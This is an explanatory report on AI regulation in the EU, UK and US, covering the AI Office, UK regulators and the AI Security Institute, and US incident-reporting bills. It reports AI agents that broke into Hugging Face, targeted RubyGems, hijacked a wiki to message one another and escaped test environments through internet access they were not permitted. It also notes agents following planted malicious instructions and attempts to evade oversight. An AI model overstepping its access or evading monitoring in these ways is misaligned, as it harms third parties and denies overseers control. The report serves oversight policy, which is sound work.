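The Office also takes reports from outsiders through three channels. Anyone can complain about an AI system it supervises, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider for breaking the rules. The third channel could be especially useful for tracing errors, because a company that uses a model every day may notice a fault that the developer has missed.

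The Commission is still writing the procedure for enforcing the rules on AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, commented on a draft of the procedure in November 2026. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supported much of the draft but asked for stronger protection for third parties who supply information.

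### Staff and money

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit at 36. McNeil reported 38 additional people, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 40 advertised posts in two units. The advertised posts add no testing capacity until they are filled, and some of these figures may refer to the same jobs.

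A rough calculation shows what a unit of 36 could do. Suppose one evaluation takes five specialists 20 working days, the period that the code treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations. That is 100 days of work. If each person works 220 days a year and the unit spends a third of its time on evaluations, it can complete

(36 × 220 ÷ 3) ÷ 100 ≈ 26 evaluations a year

This would be enough to test each of a dozen leading developers' models about twice. But developers update their models more often than that, and an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face break-in could occupy a team for months. The European Commission says the Office has invited bids from contractors to help with safety work, including evaluating AI agents.

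The Office's pay, hiring rules and slow recruitment make it hard to attract specialists. Its job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office can employ only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance their nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, until the summer of 2026. Transformer put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with.

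Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to increase staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended the same number for supervising general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 in December 2024, when the Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*).

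Expanding the safety unit from 36 people to 160 looks achievable. It would take about 30 extra staff a year, and the whole Office has grown slightly faster than that since Voss wrote. But the unit would need nearly all the new posts, and the Office has other work to staff. In November 2025 it was planning to hire 53 people for tasks that included its new responsibility for AI systems, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

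### National authorities and the case of Ireland

National authorities, which are less prepared, will oversee most high-risk systems. From August 2026, the act gives extra powers to nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the Ombudsman for Children and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. A year earlier, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked them whether they were ready. None of the seven that replied had received any resources for the work or any sign that they soon would. The government had told some of them not to expect any, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025). The council believed that only the Data Protection Commission had the necessary knowledge of AI.

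Ireland has since named 15 authorities to apply the act in their own fields and planned a national office to coordinate them. This lets regulators build on what they know about banks or workplaces. But the 15 authorities may need to hire from the same small pool of specialists, so the national office would help most by employing specialists they could all share.

The powers of the nine rights bodies mainly concern high-risk systems, so the postponement gives them more time to prepare. But the Irish government will waste that time if it does not pay for staff. Other countries are also behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be the main contact for the act, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

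### Does the act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This creates a legal difficulty because the AI Act is largely a product law, and its duties begin when a company places something on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

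The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. It is hard to argue that the break-in meets this definition, because OpenAI had meant to keep its test inside a closed environment, even though its agents reached the real world.

A better argument for covering the incident rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The act's preamble adds that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" would add little if no duty applied before release. The Commission reads the act this way and told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A company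 could reply that a preamble cannot override the articles, and that "development" refers to further work on a model already on sale.

The answer may be simpler in this case because Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part in the break-in. If Sol was already on the European market, the test took place after its release, and OpenAI had duties for it under Article 55. The research model might also be covered, depending on whether OpenAI built it from a model it was already selling. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model.

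Even if the act applies, the break-in must count as a serious incident. If the agents copied personal data, the break-in may have breached privacy law, which protects a fundamental right. Damage to Hugging Face's systems might be serious harm to property. The code of practice is clearer, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a provider's model, including cyberattacks. But the code only explains how to comply with the act and cannot extend the act to models it exempts.

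*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Sol's involvement supports the first claim. The second is more worrying for regulators, because a developer may test a new model for months before release, and during that time it is least clear whether the act applies. The Office would also have nothing to withdraw or recall, since the model would not yet be on sale.

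### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public found out, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission officials were in a better position than Benifei to know whether OpenAI had told them.

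OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. Outside researchers made the incident public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI said it could not confirm that, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident to report. The Office can now demand the records that would show which account is correct, if OpenAI still has them.

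The sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the incident. Both accounts seem to draw on the same remarks by a Commission spokesperson, so one of them may have connected the remarks to the wrong incident.

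The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki as misalignment, meaning agents behaving in ways it had not intended. The code sets a deadline for reporting security breaches but none for reporting misalignment that causes no harm, so how a company classifies an event can affect whether regulators hear about it. Reporting deadlines also cannot help with incidents a company has not noticed. According to the same article, outside researchers found the wiki after the agents had been using it for two months.

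### Too weak or too heavy

The Commission says it has the powers it needs. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the AI Act is "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

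Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute replies that requests for information are not enough to enforce the act. Benifei thinks the legal powers are sufficient but says the Office needs more political backing, money and expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could avoid a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit wants regulators to specify which repairs they can demand, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has solved the safety problem. That restriction would suit the summer's incidents better than a recall, because the agents did their damage through internet access they were not supposed to have.

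The AI Office's first four months without a fine are not strong evidence that it is weak. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that companies still took notice. Whether the Office uses its power to test a model will be a better sign of its strength, because until it does, it depends on what companies choose to tell it.

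Companies have complained more about the burden of the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that month, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* is milder, asking for flexible rules in proportion to the risk. DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticized the definition of a serious incident as vague.

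The amendment already addresses part of this criticism by postponing the high-risk rules. The duties for models with systemic risk fall on a small number of mostly large companies, for which a detailed incident report is a modest expense. The complaint about vagueness has more merit. Companies need to know whether they must report an agent that escapes from a test, and the Office needs to know too if it wants to punish those that fail to report. The Commission could clarify this in guidance, with examples, but a court might still find that Article 2 exempts models that have never been on sale. The EU's legislators would have to change the act to remove that doubt.

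## The United Kingdom's sector regulators and its AI Security Institute

In Britain, the legal powers to regulate AI and the specialists who understand it are mostly in different organisations, whereas the EU's AI Office has strong powers but few people to use them. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI as part of a wider job, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and each applies its existing laws to the companies it already supervises. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests the most capable models, but it can't make a developer give it access or repair a fault. If a model used by many companies has a fault, the institute's specialists are best able to find it but have no authority over the developer, and the regulators' authority is mostly over the companies that use the model.

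### Staff, money and powers

The government set up the Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its main job is to test new models before and after release, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026). The table compares it with three regulators: Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

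| Body | People and money | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year in 2025 | None |
| Ofcom | About 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning | Can demand information, fine online services up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and ask a court to restrict access to them |
| ICO | Roughly 1,000 staff for all its work | Can demand information and fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover; is gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses |
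| EHRC | £17.1 million a year for all its work | Can demand evidence and investigate discrimination, but cannot fine |

The funding gap is about to widen. The October 2026 Budget gave the Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The EHRC would take seven years to receive that much at its current budget.

The Institute also pays well by government standards. In 2025 it advertised its most senior technical jobs at about £145,000, much of it an allowance on top of the basic salary, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of that basic salary. This is far below what leading AI companies pay, but the Institute has attracted people from them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them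 led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such people know where to look for problems in a model. They may also have friends at the companies they test, which is a reason to publish their findings where possible.

### What the regulators told Parliament

On 4 February 2026, officials from the three regulators gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), they disagreed about what they lacked.

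Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said its main problem was money. Its annual budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties. Stephenson said it had lost 35% of its spending power. On that figure, it would need about £26 million a year to restore its 2012 spending power (17.1 ÷ 0.65), not counting the duties it has gained since. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but never did so with the EHRC.

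A small budget limits how many errors the EHRC can pursue. It supported an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. His only clear way to complain was to go to court, which he could not have afforded alone. Stephenson also cited tests of the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database, which gave false matches for black women up to 9.9% of the time. A better algorithm would reduce that error but would not change where the police choose to use facial recognition. In London, they have used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations.

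Andrew Breeze of Ofcom was more confident. Breeze said the speed of change was the biggest challenge, but that Ofcom had the resources to meet it. Its remit is limited, however. The Online Safety Act covers particular kinds of service, such as social media, search engines and pornography sites, and some AI chatbots and image generators do not fit neatly into any of them. Ofcom also has no powers over the development of the underlying models. And its specialists have to cover the estimated 150,000 services it regulates.

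William Malcolm of the ICO said the office had enough power to intervene when a company misuses personal data. New powers will let it require a report from an outside expert at the company's expense, so it can have a system examined without hiring every kind of specialist. But data protection law covers only personal data, and some of the rights it gives people are hard to apply to AI. For example, people can ask a company to delete their data, but the company may have no way to delete what a model learned from it. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about how to regulate the general models that other products depend on.

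None of the three can approve or veto a new AI product. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that does not give it a veto.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called the law "patchy and confused" and said developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. It also wanted regulators to be able to test systems before release and block dangerous ones (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Malcolm was talking about intervening against misuse of personal data, while the committee was asking who could act before anyone had been harmed, so their positions do not conflict.

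When a fault lies in a widely used AI model, it may be unclear who is responsible for getting it fixed. Suppose a letting agency's chatbot gives less helpful answers to people with foreign names. The EHRC could demand the agency's records and show that the chatbot discriminates. The ICO could require a technical report, which might trace the fault to a general model made in California. The agency could then stop using the model, but other businesses would go on using it. The ICO might have authority over the developer if the fault involved the misuse of British people's data, but proving that would be a separate, difficult case. The Institute's staff could examine the model if the developer agreed, but in 2025 the government said the renamed Institute would not focus on bias.

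### Shared skills and new tools

In February 2024 the government announced a £10 million fund to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. Divided equally among 13 regulators, that is about £770,000 each. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, each regulator could employ seven or eight for one year. At that rate, Ofcom's 60 specialists would use up the fund in 20 months. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient. A one-off grant can pay for a useful tool or a training course, but not for a permanent team.

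Regulators can spend less by sharing knowledge. Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined later. In April 2026 the forum relaunched a group in which staff from the four regulators share skills for auditing companies' AI systems (DRCF, 2026). A session in November 2025 compared the members' legal powers, and one in March 2026 covered how to demand information from companies and get useful answers. Later sessions were to cover tests on live systems and on artificial data.

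This is practical help, because a regulator that asks for the wrong records can lose months. But the forum published its first report on auditing algorithms in 2022, and four years later its members were still planning to discuss, at a high level, how to run tests. The group also adds no staff. The EHRC is not a member of the forum, but non-member regulators can ask to join the group. Breeze told the committee that four members was about right, partly because a larger forum is harder to coordinate.

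Regulators have also begun to use AI themselves. The CMA has built agents that browse websites as a customer would and record the prices, prompts and design choices they find. *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the CMA has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 others. The FCA tested whether language models could play different kinds of consumer and look for obstacles, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. The models did much of this work, but they sometimes misread web pages, and staff had to check the results.

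So far these tools mostly look for unfair website design, but regulators could use the same method to find errors in AI products. An agent could ask a bank's chatbot the same question in the name of 1,000 different customers and compare the answers. The regulator would not have to wait for a complaint. Relying on complaints was the weakness of New York City's approach to hiring software. Like any black-box test, this would not show why the chatbot treats customers differently. The regulator's own model might also make mistakes, so some of the four regulators test a tool on questions with known answers before they rely on it. This is slow because somebody has to write the answers.

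The EHRC has itself used AI to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses by theme before staff reviewed them. Stephenson said that doing this without AI would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds.

### What voluntary access has produced

The Institute's tests have given the government information that it could not easily have got elsewhere. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of hacking and other cybersecurity tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is growth of

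2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times a year

so a test that is hard for the best models one January may be easy for them the next. The latest models were improving faster still.

The tests have also led to repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people using its products to make biological weapons. OpenAI had given the testers versions of its models with some protections removed, along with unpublished internal safety policies. This went well beyond black-box access, and no law required OpenAI to provide it. Companies have good reason to cooperate when the Institute finds their security flaws for free and reports them privately.

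Companies have less reason to cooperate when a test might delay a product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and shared it with the Institute only afterwards. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In such a dispute the Institute can warn the company and advise ministers, who also have few options. In October Narayan made a request to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*).

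The Institute was among the organisations whose AI agents went beyond what their operators intended in the summer of 2026. Narayan told Parliament that the Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access for the test. Narayan also said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of the summer's incidents, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

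The Institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results, and began to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run. That is a good response, but the Institute was investigating itself. The NTSB's arrangement avoids this problem in aviation. The incident also shows that government testing can create risks. A government that wants more testing has to pay for secure places to do it.

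Narayan has also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The team will share £115 million with a programme on AI and biological threats. Like California's Office of Emergency Services, it would need the developer's logs to find out why an agent misbehaved.

### The American counterpart

The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

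| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, beginning with agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |
| Power to order changes | None | None when it was renamed in 2025 |

Despite its smaller budget, CAISI found two serious security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Used together, they could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

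CAISI can also test some models without asking for permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets people download their parameters. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The British Institute can examine such models in the same way, but repairing a model would not fix the copies people have already downloaded.

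CAISI has the advantage of being close to the developers, since most of the leading Western AI companies are American. The British business committee noted that most of the advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain can still set conditions for selling a model to British customers. Breeze told the human rights committee that large technology companies have big investments in Britain and have generally responded well to regulation. Ofcom has more trouble with small foreign services that have little to lose by ignoring it.

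### One regulator or many

Those who want to keep oversight with the existing regulators argue that AI is too varied for one body. Stephenson pointed out that AI includes narrow tools, such as facial recognition, and general chatbots. A medical regulator knows which mistakes can hurt a patient, and a financial regulator knows how a bank makes a loan. These regulators already have legal powers, while a new agency would spend its first years recruiting. Stephenson advised funding the existing regulators properly first and paying for them to work together.

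Breeze said only that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Computer Weekly's report that the regulators favoured such a body goes further than the transcript.

The arrangement works worst where no strong regulator exists. Stephenson gave the example of the tax authority, which used AI to find people still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had returned through Ireland and across the land border, so the travel data did not record their return. Healthcare has specialist regulators who might ask about such errors before a system goes into use, but oversight of social security is much weaker.

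Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, compared AI to medicines, which are also useful, profitable and sometimes dangerous, and have their own regulator. The committee's report proposed a single independent body that would take complaints, monitor harm, set codes of practice and punish companies. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, reports that high-risk systems would need approval before use and that the regulator could take systems off the market. People like the Uber Eats driver would at least know where to complain, and one team could trace a fault through every company that uses the same model.

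The comparison with medicines is weaker for approval before sale. A drug has a stated use and dose, so a trial can test it under the conditions in which patients will take it. A general model has too many uses to test them all. Approval would work better for narrower systems, such as software that flags benefit fraud, where the regulator can define a wrong answer and count how often it occurs.

Dividing the work seems better than either extreme. Sector regulators could keep deciding whether a bank or hospital uses AI safely, while one national body with a legal right to test models dealt with faults that come from the developer. The Institute already has the staff to do the national body's job, but turning it into a regulator could make companies less open with it. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the Institute a right of access and leaving fines and orders to another body.

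In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by October 2026 it had not introduced a bill, according to Rough. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them. In September Narayan told the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

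In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (October 2026), Narayan argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. Narayan gave the example of early laws to protect children in factories, which achieved little until Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. But those inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and the Institute has no legal right to enter an AI company.

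## Proposals for a national system of AI incident reporting and investigation

The United States has no single office that collects reports of AI failures. Companies report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, injuries from medical devices to the FDA, and some frontier-model incidents to state agencies. The government may learn of most other failures only if a journalist writes about them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

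Since 2024, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed several national systems for reporting and investigating AI incidents. They mostly agree that the government should be able to learn from failures across the industry, but they disagree about whether companies should have to report and whether an event should count as an incident if nobody was hurt.

### Why one office should see all the reports

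Here is an invented example. Fifty companies sell health assistants built on the same model, and people use them 2 million times a month in total. After an update, the model recommends a harmful dose of a medicine once in every 20,000 uses. That makes

2,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 100 harmful errors a month

Most users never connect their symptoms with the advice, and only 5% of the errors lead to a complaint. The 50 companies receive five complaints between them, so at least 45 companies hear nothing that month. If each complaint is equally likely to go to any of the companies, the chance that all five go to different ones is

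49/50 × 48/50 × 47/50 × 46/50 ≈ 0.81

In about four months out of five, no company gets more than one complaint. The average company gets one every ten months and will probably treat it as a one-off. In those ten months, the fault causes about 1,000 harmful errors. An office that received all the complaints would have five similar ones in the first month.

The office would see the connection only if the reports named the model and its version. Otherwise they would look like five mistakes by five different products. The reports also would not show how common the fault was, since five complaints could come from 100 errors if users reported 5% of them, or from ten if they reported half. As with robotaxi crashes, calculating an error rate would also require figures on how much the products were used. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*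 (2025), Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said people trust aviation more because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile.

The model's developer could collect the complaints instead, if all 50 companies passed them on. This would be cheaper, and the developer could correct the fault directly. But the public would depend on the developer to admit the problem, and no single developer would notice a weakness that several share, such as the leaky test environments of summer 2026.

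A good system could also raise the share of errors that people report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The reporting rate for AI errors is unlikely to reach 91%, because bad advice to a patient, for example, can be harder to notice than a bird strike. The study still supports giving several groups a way to report errors.

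### What public databases can and cannot replace

Volunteers and researchers already run several public collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. In some ways these work better than an official system would, because they don't need a company's cooperation, they cover industries that have no regulator, and anyone can read them. A regulator can also use them to check its own records and ask why a company never reported a failure that appeared in the news.

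Counts of recorded incidents cannot show how often AI fails. Bloomberg Government reported that the number of incidents recorded by the OECD rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. AI may have failed more often, but people may also have used it more, or journalists may have become more interested in its mistakes.

News reports also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one linked to unexpected braking and the other to a misidentified stop sign. A database that sorts events by type of harm and general technical cause might put both in the same category, even though they would need different repairs. The AI Incident Database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that its data were skewed. An investigator with the developer's records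 could check whether the fault came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

Companies have little involvement in independent databases of AI incidents. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The paper examined nine industries where failures can be dangerous, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

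### Five proposals

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposed combining several reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents by law, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a channel too. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) then set out what a mandatory report should contain. CSET repeated its call for mandatory reporting later that year, according to *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025).

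*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes an entirely voluntary system. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, prefers a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. Caroline Jeanmarie, its director of US AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report the most serious incidents and could report the rest voluntarily.

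Two bills in Congress differ on whether AI developers should have to report incidents. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would set up voluntary reporting. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for it. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting compulsory for developers of the most advanced models, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported that Moran introduced it on June 25, about four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

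| Proposal | Events covered | Who reports | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Certain incidents by law; others voluntarily | Organisations, individuals, the public | An independent outside body |
| Federation of American Scientists | Incidents and hazards | Anyone, voluntarily | Probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| The Future Society | By law: deaths, disrupted infrastructure, threats involving weapons of mass destruction. Voluntarily: near misses and operational failures | Companies | The federal government |
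| Warner's bill | Events that materially increase certain risks | Companies, public bodies, civil society, academic researchers, all voluntarily | NIST |
| Moran's bill | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches, attempts to evade oversight | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates, by law | The Commerce Department |

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The bills may have more support in the next Congress. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a group on AI safety, with Moran as a co-chair. The group plans to promote bipartisan bills on responding to AI security incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

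### What counts as an incident

The proposals differ most clearly when applied to particular cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in and a hiring tool that wrongly rejects women.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan would cover both the break-in and the biased hiring tool, because it uses the OECD's definitions, which include hazards and violations of human rights. Warner's bill would probably cover the break-in even if nobody was hurt, because it defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of endangering "human life, health, property, or the environment". That definition leaves out civil rights, so the hiring tool would not count. Moran's bill would also leave out the hiring tool, but it would probably cover the break-in, since it lists attempts to evade human oversight.

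Under the Future Society's plan, reporting the break-in would be voluntary unless it threatened critical infrastructure or involved weapons of mass destruction. California's law has much the same gap. Jeanmarie described the plan seven months before the break-in became public, when a list based on deaths and disrupted infrastructure looked more adequate than it does now.

The usual argument against compulsory reporting of near misses is that companies would send in thousands of trivial reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not produce much useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. Moran's list comes fairly close to this even though it includes events that hurt nobody, because an incident can be narrowly defined and serious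 without causing an injury.

A sensible rule would require reports of a short list of near misses, such as an agent accessing a system its operator had not authorised it to use or disabling the software that monitors it. Automatic counts would be enough for common events such as blocked requests. The list would need regular revision. Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department consult developers, academics and security experts on the thresholds. Warner's bill would have NIST publish nonbinding guidance with examples of what "materially increases" a risk.

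### Who reports, and how soon

A voluntary system works best when companies think reporting will help them more than it hurts them. They may report a strange bug that others have also seen, but they have less reason to report a failure that shows they ignored a warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes systems that help an industry learn from those that hold companies accountable. One system rarely does both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from admitting mistakes. The paper suggests that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

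CSET's mixture of reporting channels fits this advice. The law would cover the failures that a company has most reason to hide, while engineers and users could report the rest through the other channels. With separate channels, nobody might connect reports of the same event. Warner's bill would help by having NIST give all such reports a single identifier.

Small companies could struggle with compulsory reporting. Moran's bill avoids most of this problem by covering only developers of designated models, but in the invented example the complaints go to the 50 companies that sell the health assistants. A system that took reports only from the model's developer might miss all five complaints. The remedy is to ask less of small companies. A seller could send a short notice naming the product, the model and the harm, and the developer could supply the technical details. At one complaint every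 ten months, even a three-hour form would take the average seller less than four hours a year. Storing logs and investigating failures would take much more work, so the developer should do most of it when the fault is in its model.

Voluntary reports need no deadline, but Moran's bill would require a developer to file a first report within seven days of discovering a danger and to add more information as it became available. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help.

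A seven-day deadline leaves time to save logs that a company deletes after 30 days, but the bill could add an alert on the first day for incidents that are still going on.

### What a report should contain

CSET recommends that governments publish a standard format for incident reports. Its main components are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a similar format with 29 criteria, most of them optional. It would let countries compare incidents even if their laws differ, but each country would still have to decide who must report incidents and who will investigate them.

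These broad formats are good for counting harms, but Ezell and colleagues ask for more precise details about AI agents to help find causes. A report should give the model's exact version and settings. It should also list each tool the agent used, the tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do, and whether the agent needed a password or other credentials.

In the health example, a report under a general format might record that a chatbot gave bad advice and a patient was ill for two days. Five such reports could look unrelated. If each one also included the model's version, an analyst could see that all five errors happened after the same update. If the chatbots looked up doses in an outside database, the field for tools might show that all five products used the same one, and that the model was not at fault.

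Croxton and colleagues want forms to accept as much information as possible but require as little as possible, so that companies are not discouraged from reporting. This partly conflicts with investigators' need for detail, but software can fill in the version, the time and the list of tools automatically. OpenAI already lets users include a conversation's ID number when they report a problem, so its staff can find the logs. If a national form asked for the same number, a patient could make a useful report without understanding anything about the model.

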